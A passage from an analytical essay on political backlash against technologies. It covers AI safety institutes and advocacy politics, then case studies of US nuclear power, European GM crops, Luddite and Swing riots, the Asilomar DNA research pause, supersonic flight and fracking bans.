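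Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security. The word "censorship" recalls the fight over social media, in which many conservatives came to see "trust and safety" teams as people who removed their posts. That fight probably hurt AI safety work by making the word "safety" sound partisan, though enthusiasm for AI and dislike of regulation also contributed.

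Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Days earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A White House official later praised that speech for moving the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

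Much of the technical work continued under the new names. In 2025, the two institutes tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic and found weaknesses that the companies then fixed. Britain also launched a £15 million fund for alignment research that July. At least within government, research on bias and fairness lost more than research on catastrophic misuse did.

The size of the American center, CAISI, matters more now that several proposals depend on it. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a plan that would make developers submit models to CAISI before release. The center could not block a model, and developers could release one if the center missed its deadline. If the center were too understaffed to meet its deadlines, developers would therefore only have to wait a short time before releasing models it had not finished testing.

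Partisanship has made it harder to strengthen the center. In September, Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Most of the pressure for stronger rules that month came from Democrats, but the Associated Press reported some Republican exceptions. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Majority Leader John Thune was working on legislation with Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

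### Safety researchers and the wider opposition

AI safety researchers and the public often oppose the same companies for different reasons. Many safety researchers worry most about losing control of future systems, while the campaigns in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* were about systems that people had already encountered. The paper sorts the targets of 43 campaigns into five groups, which include automated decisions, system design and environmental damage but not human extinction. However, its researchers looked for affected people making specific demands, so they were unlikely to find many campaigns about dangers that hadn't happened yet.

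Safety advocates disagree about whether to join a popular movement. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the commentator Anton Leicht argues that popular causes such as data center moratoriums don't necessarily make good policy. He fears that a movement with many demands would stop addressing the risk of extinction and damage the credibility of experts. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and will listen to whichever groups have organized. He thinks the problem that concerns researchers, a few executives having too much power, is also the source of worries about jobs, surveillance and children.

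The evidence from 2026 gives each of them some support. Data center campaigns won nearly every local vote, but the resulting rules contain nothing about testing models, as Leicht would expect. On the other hand, years of quiet work by experts did not produce a federal safety law. A Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's office in March drew at most a couple of hundred people, too few to put much pressure on Congress without allies.

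An alliance also associates researchers with angry people they can't control. In April, police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. He had reportedly posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns against advanced AI. PauseAI condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had earlier parted ways with its new head of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips emerged of him talking about burning down AI labs. Sherman said he regretted the language.

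Senator Bernie Sanders has come closest to combining the two sets of demands, calling for both a halt to new data centers and a ban on superintelligence. In February he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on the risk of extinction from AI. The ban also has support beyond the left. According to the Center for AI Safety, a bipartisan coalition produced an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, and the letter has more than 50,000 signatures. But its supporters don't necessarily oppose data centers, and residents who want a data center moved farther away may have no opinion about superintelligence.

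## Nuclear power and genetically modified crops, where backlash slowed a technology

Nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops have faced political resistance for decades, whereas restrictions on AI are too recent to show its long-term effects. Both technologies met organized opposition soon after reaching the market, then stalled in some rich countries while spreading in others. The effect of this opposition is clearer for GM crops, because European governments stopped approving them. For nuclear power, it is harder to separate from the effects of high interest rates, slower growth in demand and the industry's own mistakes.

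### The collapse of American reactor orders

American utilities first ordered reactors in large numbers in 1966 and 1967, when General Electric and Westinghouse offered to build them at fixed prices that competed with coal. A second wave of orders peaked in 1973. That year, the Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. The actual share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s.

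The collapse in reactor orders began in 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident, which is often blamed for it. In the second half of 1974, utilities postponed about half of their nuclear projects and canceled nine reactors. A federal report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* attributed this to the utilities' worsening finances and lower forecasts of demand. In 1975 and 1976, cancellations exceeded new orders by nine. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

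On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but thousands of people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier. In his essay on AI, Klee recounts that 200,000 people protested against nuclear power in New York that September, and that the film's star, Jane Fonda, gave a speech there.

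No American utility started building a new reactor between 1977 and 2013, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. Of 253 reactors ordered, utilities canceled 71 before construction and abandoned 50 partway through, according to an antinuclear group cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *The bumpy road to nuclear energy*. The *Abridged history of reactor and fuel cycle technologies development* gives a similar total of about 120. But utilities finished many reactors they had begun earlier, so the number in operation kept growing through the 1980s.

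The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 was far worse and spread radioactive material across Europe. The share of Finns with a positive opinion of nuclear energy fell from 35 to 22 percent. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. The world's nuclear capacity kept growing, but more slowly. By April 2026, more than 400 reactors were operating in 31 countries and about 70 were under construction, according to Fortune's *40 years after Chernobyl Iran war pushes world toward nuclear again* (2026).

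### How changing the rules raised costs

An American utility needed one license to build a reactor and another to run it. It could start building before engineers had finished the design, and regulators could demand changes during construction. Between 1971 and 1978, the number of federal guides to acceptable reactor design and construction rose from 21 to 143, according to the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, quoted in the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023).

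A late change costs much more than the new part itself. Suppose a new rule requires rerouting a pipe through a beam that is already in place. Engineers have to check whether the beam can take a hole and, if it can't, redesign the pipes. Other crews may have to stop work in the meantime. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, even a small adjustment needed an engineer's evaluation, a new drawing and formal approval. This took days or weeks, and there were thousands of such changes.

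A 1980 study found that workers at nuclear construction sites lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours to crowding and coordination with other crews, and almost 6 hours redoing work. Changing rules directly explain some of the repeated work, but the shortages of materials and tools may have been due to bad management.

Delay also adds interest. Analysts often quote a reactor's "overnight cost", which is what it would cost if the builder could finish it in one night and pay no interest. If the builder instead spends the money at an even rate over T years, at an interest rate r, then

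total cost = overnight cost × (eʳᵀ − 1) / (rT)

where e is about 2.718. At 10 percent interest, a reactor with an overnight cost of $1 billion costs $1.37 billion if construction takes 6 years and $1.93 billion if it takes 12. Opponents who delay a project can therefore make it much more expensive without changing anything about the reactor. Diablo Canyon took 17 years and $5.6 billion, according to Lanouette, in *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*.

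### The dispute over nuclear costs

Rising reactor costs are probably due to the technology itself if they occur everywhere, but politics and management are more likely causes if they occur only in some countries. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus tested this by comparing the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. They concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend", according to the Breakthrough Institute's summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. Costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, which was an outlier, and they fell steadily in South Korea. A single South Korean utility designs, builds and runs all the country's reactors, and it began with imported designs that other countries had already tested.

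Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that overnight costs omit interest, which is a large expense for a project that takes many years. They also pointed out that even in Lovering's figures, costs had fallen in the modern era only in South Korea, and that the South Korean data came from the utility and had not been independently audited.

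Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues note in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors* that interest made up an average of 46 percent of the upfront cost of American reactors. In their own data on 180 reactors, the median project went 65 percent over budget. Overruns averaged 117 percent for reactors, compared with 13 percent for plants that burn fuels such as coal and gas.

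The critics are right that Lovering and her colleagues overstated their conclusion. But the differences between countries are real, and Koomey and his colleagues agree that cost trends depend on each country's institutions and laws. Omitting interest also makes the possible effect of political resistance look smaller, because delay is one of the main ways opponents raise costs.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), a study by engineers at MIT, found that the cost of an American reactor more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Building the same design repeatedly didn't lower the cost, and for three of the four most common designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

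The study then divided the cost of one standard design into 61 categories and compared the costs in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase. A federal database used in the study lists many causes, including new safety rules, builders' reactions to them, constant redesign and low morale.

Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated the share due to safety rules by modeling the containment building, the steel and concrete structure meant to keep radioactive material from escaping. They attributed about 30 percent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with construction. The Institute for Progress applies that figure to the whole plant between 1976 and 1988, which the study doesn't support. The building's direct costs were only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total. The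 30 percent estimate leaves out costs that safety rules added through design changes or low morale, so the full effect of regulation could be larger.

### Whether the backlash or the economy stopped construction

Cost and demand explain the timing of the collapse better than the 1979 accident does. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7 percent a year to 1 or 2 percent in the 1970s, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered. Borrowing also became more expensive, with the prime rate reaching 12 percent in 1974 and passing 20 percent in 1980. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) reports that 40 percent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Construction costs had risen by 190 percent over the 48 reactors finished before the accident, according to the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy*.

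But the antinuclear movement began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so earlier cancellations could still have had political causes. California passed a law in 1976 that barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Legislators refused to exempt the two planned Sundesert reactors, and the utility canceled them in 1978. In New Hampshire, police arrested more than 1,400 protesters at the Seabrook site in 1977.

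Slow growth in demand also can't explain why utilities kept building coal plants. American power stations generated almost twice as much electricity from coal in 1990 as in 1973. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger environmental attitudes and policies, but coal plants did not. This suggests that local opposition made reactors more expensive, although other factors specific to nuclear construction may also have raised costs in those states.

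The accident made an existing decline worse. Lovering and colleagues found that reactors under construction at the time ended up with median costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke attributes this largely to changes that regulators required during construction. Costs were already climbing, so the later plants would probably have cost more anyway. Fast construction was still possible under the new rules, since one reactor, St. Lucie 2 in Florida, took only six years.

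Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, give the accident much more weight. They estimate that the country could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths by replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power, using the government's goal of 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000 as their baseline. Utilities had been abandoning that goal since 1974, so most of the loss can't be due to the accident.

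The backlash seems to have turned a slump in reactor orders into a halt lasting more than 30 years. Without it, utilities would still have canceled dozens of reactors in the 1970s, but they might have started ordering again when interest rates fell. Cheap gas would have made new orders less likely from the 1990s on.

### Chernobyl and the democracies

Democracies had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), compares growth in the number of operating reactors before and after Chernobyl in 34 countries. After the accident, growth in the average democracy fell by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors a year, depending on what else the analysis took into account. In other countries it fell by about 0.3, but this drop disappeared in the simplest version of the analysis.

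Their explanation is that rival industries exploited public fear and that elected politicians were open to persuasion. Before Chernobyl, American members of Congress did not become more antinuclear when they received more money from fossil fuel companies. Afterward, they cast more antinuclear votes when they received larger donations, especially on close bills. Newspapers that had carried more fossil fuel advertising before the accident published more antinuclear articles after it. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began giving many more speeches against nuclear power, but not against other health threats.

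This is good evidence that rival industries joined the backlash, but weaker evidence that they stopped reactors from being built. Companies may have given money to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. The paper also counts reactors when they start operating, not when utilities order them. American utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978, so few would have opened after the late 1980s even without Chernobyl.

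Some countries also fit the theory badly. Japan, a democracy, went on opening reactors through the 1990s. South Korea counts as undemocratic in the study because of its government in 1985, but it held free presidential elections in 1987 and kept building reactors.

### What happened to nuclear safety

Scrutiny did make reactors safer. Early designers ignored earthquakes until a company proposed a plant at Bodega Bay, near California's San Andreas fault. Protesters who fought plants such as Diablo Canyon and Seabrook learned enough engineering to find specific faults in them, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own inspection body, and regulators improved operator training. American reactors ran at under 60 percent of capacity in 1980 and at about 90 percent by the early 2000s, partly because they had fewer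 unplanned shutdowns. After Chernobyl, engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same type.

The halt in construction also kept old reactors running. Makarin and colleagues find that after Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by nearly four years relative to reactors elsewhere. They cite estimates that newer designs would suffer core damage 3 to 60 times in 100 million years of operation, and older ones about 1,000 times. These estimates come from engineering models because serious accidents are too rare to measure the difference directly.

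AI Impacts goes further, claiming that countries building reactors today still use designs from before 1970. This is true of the basic reactor types, but it understates how much their safety systems have changed. The Westinghouse AP1000, for example, can cool itself after an accident without pumps or an operator's help. This feature also made its containment building more expensive, because the steel and concrete layers had to be separate and each had to be thicker.

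Much of the risk moved to coal. In 2007, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that air pollution from coal power in Europe caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, while nuclear power caused fewer than 0.1. Many environmentalists of the 1970s had considered coal the better choice, at least for a few decades. Germany closed reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, in Japan, and burned more fossil fuel as a result. According to research by Stephen Jarvis and colleagues, cited by Makarin, Qian and Wang, the extra fossil fuel cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through air pollution.

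Makarin and colleagues estimate that the world has lost 318 million years of life since Chernobyl, but they warn against taking the number literally. The estimate assumes that the world would otherwise have gained another 389 reactors, and it counts each reactor as having the health benefit of a whole plant. Since many plants have several reactors, the estimate is probably much too high. A far smaller loss could still exceed the harm from all nuclear accidents so far.

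### Europe's moratorium on GM crops

A GM crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered in a laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. Most GM crops on the market resist insects or survive a weedkiller that would otherwise harm them. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996. Europeans were not hostile at first. Tomato paste made from GM tomatoes sold well when two British supermarket chains introduced it that year, with clear labels and a low price.

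In March 1996, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Ministers had spent years insisting that beef was safe. The crisis badly damaged public trust in the officials who were now vouching for GM food, although BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification. That autumn, the first American GM soybeans reached Europe mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers couldn't avoid them. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the shipments. In 1998, the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. The Royal Society later judged his experiment badly flawed, but by then newspapers were calling GM products "Frankenstein foods".

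Supermarkets responded faster than governments. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, and most of its larger competitors followed within about a year. The change cost them little, because ordinary soy was available and GM soy had no benefit shoppers could notice; the main benefits went to farmers and seed companies. Once the large chains had promised to avoid GM ingredients, European farmers had little reason to plant GM crops, even where they were legal.

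The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although it never passed a law against them. Approval depended on votes by national governments, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block applications until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing. The halt ended when the European Commission allowed imports of a type of GM sweet corn. By then, the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay".

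The end of the moratorium changed little on European farms. The only GM crop they grow commercially is an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, mostly in Spain. Since 2015, national governments have been able to ban GM crops without giving a scientific reason, and 17 countries soon did so for their whole territory. But Europe imports large quantities of GM soy to feed its animals. Meat and milk from those animals need no GM label, so the soy never became an issue in supermarkets.

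### The effect in Africa and Asia

EU rules affect farmers outside the EU because exporters have to prove what a shipment contains. Food needs a label if more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient is GM, and for years the EU turned away any shipment with a trace of a GM variety it hadn't approved. A country that grows both GM and non-GM versions of a crop therefore has to keep the two separate all the way from field to port, which is expensive for small farms.

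In 2002, Zambia refused American maize during a food crisis because some of it was GM. Its officials cited health, but they also feared that farmers would plant the grain and endanger exports to Europe. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg, who wrote *Starved for Science*, blames European influence for keeping GM crops out of most of Africa. He points to aid programs that helped governments write European-style rules and to campaigns by European charities. He also calculated that few African exports to Europe were at risk, which suggests that fear of losing the market mattered more than the rules.

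In 2004, the American company Monsanto gave up its plans to sell GM wheat after farmers warned that buyers in Europe and Japan might refuse it.

Countries have also blocked or abandoned GM crops for reasons other than European pressure. India's government halted an insect-resistant eggplant in 2010 because Indian scientists, farmers and state governments objected, even though its own regulator had approved it. Burkina Faso gave up GM cotton several years later because the fibers were too short to get a good price. Argentina and Brazil still sell Europe large amounts of GM soy for animal feed. Import rules seem to have discouraged crops that people eat directly much more than crops used for animal feed or clothing.

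### The cost in yields and lives

In 2014, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies and found that GM crops raised yields by an average of 22 percent and reduced pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were larger in poor countries. But farmers who choose GM seed may be more skilled or have better land, and not all of the studies corrected for this.

Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender tried to avoid the problem by using national yields. They compared yields before and after GM seed became available, for crops with and without GM varieties, in countries that allowed GM crops and countries that banned them. In 2023 they estimated that bans had limited the worldwide gain from GM crops to about a third of its potential, and that poor countries would benefit most from lifting the bans. This assumes that countries with bans would have gained as much as similar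 countries that allowed the seed.

Other evidence is less favorable. The US National Academies concluded in 2016 that American yields had risen no faster after GM crops arrived than before. In India, Keshav Kranthi and Glenn Stone argued in 2020 that fertilizer and other changes explained most of the rise in cotton yields that GM supporters had celebrated. They also argued that farmers were again spending heavily on insecticide.

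These findings fit together more easily if GM crops mainly prevent harvest losses. Insect resistance helps most where pests are severe and farmers can't afford to spray, while weedkiller tolerance mostly saves labor. Europe, with its mild climate and well-equipped farms, probably lost much less from its own restrictions than Africa did.

The most serious accusation concerns Golden Rice, a GM variety that contains a source of vitamin A, which many poor children lack. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of delays in approving it. Stone and Dominic Glover replied that the rice had not been ready, because breeders were still struggling to match the yields of ordinary varieties. If so, regulation did not keep it from farmers for much of that time. The Philippines approved the rice for planting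 in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 after a challenge by farmers and campaigners.

### GM safety and gene editing

The 2016 National Academies report found no good evidence that the GM foods on sale were less safe to eat than ordinary food. Safety testing can still catch a bad product. In the mid-1990s, researchers discovered that a soybean with a Brazil nut gene could cause allergic reactions, and the company developing it dropped it. But this happened before the European backlash, so it supports testing but not the moratorium.

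Expensive approvals also narrowed what companies developed. A 2011 industry-funded survey put the average cost of bringing a new GM trait to market at $136 million, about a quarter of it for regulation. Universities and small firms can rarely afford that, which helps to explain why a few large companies kept selling the same two traits in the same few crops. By adding to the cost of approval, campaigners helped to increase the corporate control of seed that some of them disliked.

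Some substitutes had their own risks. European farmers without insect-resistant crops spray more insecticide. Breeders can also expose seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and the EU exempts the resulting plants from most of its GM rules. But Europe avoided a problem that became common in America, where heavy use of one weedkiller on crops that tolerate it led to weeds that survive it too.

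The EU is now loosening its rules for gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018, the EU's highest court ruled that the GM rules applied to edited plants. In December 2025, more than 20 years after the moratorium ended, negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to treat plants with a limited number of edits much like conventional plants. The deal excludes plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticide, and older kinds of GM crops remain under the strict rules.

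### What the two cases have in common

Four conditions were present in both cases.

| | Nuclear power in the United States | GM crops in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger event | Three Mile Island | BSE and unlabeled soybeans |
| Reason to distrust regulators | Until 1975, one agency both promoted and regulated reactors | Officials had insisted that beef was safe |
| Who could stop a project | Regulators, courts, states and utilities | National governments, the Commission and supermarkets |
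| Substitute | Coal, then gas | Ordinary seed and imported feed |

Protests and a food scare were not enough to stop these technologies in France and the United States, where some of these conditions were missing. France had large antinuclear protests in the 1970s, but it had little coal or gas of its own, and local councils could not easily block its state utility. By the 1990s the country got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors. In the United States, food regulators required no special approval or label for most GM crops. In 2000, a GM maize approved only for animals turned up in taco shells, and the companies recalled them. No ban followed, and GM varieties now cover more than 90 percent of the country's soybean and maize fields.

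Distrust can also extend to a whole government. Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* describes how Taiwan built its reactors under authoritarian rule and how opposition to them became part of the movement for democracy. The party that grew out of that movement later closed all the reactors, the last in 2025.

Nuclear plants take much longer to build in the West than in East Asia, which may be partly because more people can stop a project. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) proposes that the independence of local governments is part of the reason. On Long Island, New York, a utility finished the Shoreham plant after 12 years and $4.2 billion, but the county and the state refused to help plan for an evacuation. The plant closed in 1989 without operating commercially.

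People could refuse these technologies more easily because substitutes were available. Voters could reject a reactor and still have electricity, and shoppers could avoid GM soy without paying noticeably more for food. Resistance can weaken when a substitute becomes expensive or unreliable. Fortune attributes part of the current revival of nuclear power to the war in the Middle East, which made dependence on imported oil and gas look more dangerous.

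## Luddites, DNA research, supersonic flight and fracking, where the outcomes differed

Resistance slowed nuclear power and GM crops for decades, but it doesn't always have that effect. English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s failed to stop their spread. Scientists and a city council halted some genetic research in the 1970s, then let it resume within months. Opponents of supersonic airliners and of fracking had more lasting success, but only in some places.

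### Machine-breaking in England

Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers known as Luddites broke into English workshops and smashed machinery. Their demands varied by trade. Stocking makers around Nottingham had worked on knitting frames for generations, and mainly wanted employers to stop cutting pay, hiring untrained workers and selling shoddy goods. In Yorkshire, skilled men called croppers, who trimmed woolen cloth with hand shears, wanted to keep out a machine that did the same job.

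Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813, the authorities at York hanged 17 men. The historian E. P. Thompson cites figures showing that the number of machine-driven shears in Yorkshire rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. By then, about three-quarters of the croppers had too little work or none.

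Farm workers began the "Captain Swing" riots in Kent in August 1830. The riots, named after the signature on threatening letters, grew to more than 3,000 incidents. One main target was the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm worker's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one person do the work of about five.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether the machines caused the riots. They used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate machines, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without one.

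That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type, since early machines were profitable only for wheat and farmers planted less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines and about half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, soil had made no difference to unrest, which suggests that the machines caused the difference.

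On this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, but the number shouldn't be taken literally because each recorded machine probably stands for several. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes appear in the advertisements. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the riots.

Machines had about a third as much effect on riots in parishes near manufacturing towns, where workers could find other jobs. In a post for LSE, Caprettini and Voth conclude that governments may do better to provide welfare and alternative work than to slow the adoption of new technology.

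Soldiers put down the Swing riots too, and courts passed 252 death sentences, of which the government carried out 19. But these rioters may have achieved more than the Luddites. A 2017 working paper version of the same study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the areas with riots. This finding calls for caution because the article published in 2020 leaves it out. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé had reached a similar view in 1969. They pointed out that farm labor was cheap, so many farmers lost little by giving up their machines.

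### The pause in DNA research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried about creating a dangerous microbe by accident. In 1974, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other combined bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer.

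The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, scientists met with lawyers and journalists at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The two main principles, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, were that researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment and that its strictness should match the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976, and laboratories that ignored them could lose their funding.

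Some scientists thought the precautions would hold back research too much. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told an earlier meeting that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer. He thought researchers should accept some risk to themselves.

The public joined the argument in June 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier DNA experiments. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, disliked Harvard and warned that "a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory, according to Cambridge Day (2026). The city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month halt. It covered only experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the halt, and accounts differ on whether it lasted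 six or seven months in total.

The council also appointed a board of residents, none of whom had done biological research. Its members included a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company. They met twice a week for four months and, like a jury, heard arguments from both sides. They recommended letting the research continue under a stricter version of the NIH guidelines. In February 1977, Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then joined a unanimous vote for the board's rules, according to Dalton's report at the time, *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

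Harvard responded much as AI companies have responded to state laws. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that the university wanted the federal government to control the safety standards, largely because of its friction with Cambridge. Congress did not pass such a law, and eight other cities and two states adopted their own rules.

The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared. By the early 1980s, most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. Cambridge kept its own system and in 1981 extended it to companies, which had to accept annual inspections and pay for enforcement staff, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Biogen opened a laboratory there soon afterward, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city. Sam Lipson, a city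 health official, told Cambridge Day that clear rules helped attract them. Harvard and MIT, which trained many of the scientists those companies wanted, were probably a bigger attraction.

The rules on DNA research affected who got results first. In 1978, a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its work to a high-security military laboratory in England, where the experiment failed. The company Genentech succeeded that year with synthetic DNA, which the strictest rules didn't cover. The first genetically engineered insulin went on sale in 1982, so any delay to the technology as a whole was short.

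### Supersonic airliners

President John F. Kennedy committed the United States in 1963 to building a supersonic airliner. Britain and France were already working together on Concorde, and the Soviet Union was designing the Tu-144. By 1971, the US government had spent nearly $1 billion on the American plane. In *Advice and Dissent* (1974), the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel write that the project had survived technical setbacks and unfavorable official reviews under three presidents before public opposition stopped it.

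Opponents wanted Congress to end the funding, partly because of sonic booms, the shock waves from a plane flying faster than sound, which people on the ground hear as a crack like thunder. In 1964, the Air Force flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months to test how people would react, and received 15,000 complaints, according to MiGFlug's *The Boeing 2707*. Scientists also warned that a large fleet could damage the ozone layer. In March 1971, the House voted against the plane by 215 to 204, and the Senate by 51 to 46. The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* reported that President Nixon personally lobbied undecided senators until the vote.

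The plane also had serious problems of its own. Boeing had to abandon its original wing design, which was too heavy and complex, and costs kept rising, according to HistoryLink. American Heritage's *A couple of big mistakes in developing our own SST* argues that the cancellation saved the United States from a commercial disaster, because supersonic flight burns so much fuel. No manufacturer could afford to develop a supersonic airliner without public money, so a narrow vote in Congress was enough to end the project.

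Concorde supports the economic explanation. Only British Airways and Air France flew it regularly, from 1976 to 2003, and they never had more than 14 in service. But resistance had also reduced the number of routes it could fly, so the effects of economics and resistance are hard to separate. In 1973, the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission, which ruled out supersonic service between New York and Los Angeles.

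The 1973 rule limited speed because regulators couldn't say how loud a boom people would tolerate. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency said at the time that planes might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. But companies had little reason to build such a plane while the rule applied equally to quiet and loud ones.

In January 2025, a small test plane built by Boom Supersonic broke the sound barrier over California. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land, according to FLYING's *Trump Orders End to Ban on Overland Supersonic Flight* (2025). In June 2026, the agency proposed replacing the ban with a noise limit that would let planes exceed the speed of sound if the change in air pressure at the ground stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom measured about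 2 pounds per square foot.

Pilots can meet the limit by flying high and only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warmer air below, so the shock waves bend upward before they reach the ground. NASA is also testing an aircraft whose shape reduces the boom to a quiet "sonic thump" (Rowe, 2026, *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*).

In March 2026, the House passed a bill to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land, and a Senate committee approved a similar one in July, according to AviationPros' *Boom Supersonic-friendly US Senate bill advances to floor debate*. Final noise standards are due by June 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The FAA seems not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the ban has lasted 53 years.

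### Fracking in New York and France

Fracking releases oil and gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure until it cracks. Combined with horizontal drilling, it opened up huge deposits in the 2000s. Opponents feared polluted water, heavy truck traffic and damage to the climate, and many wanted a complete ban. France's parliament passed one in July 2011, before the country had a fracking industry. New York banned the technique in December 2014, after a six-year state environmental review that officials had expected to take about a year. Both bans remain in force.

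Meanwhile, companies drilled thousands of wells across the border in Pennsylvania, and in 2019 the United States became a net exporter of energy for the first time in decades. New York's ban kept the state's gas in the ground but had little effect on the country's total production. New Yorkers went on burning gas from Pennsylvania.

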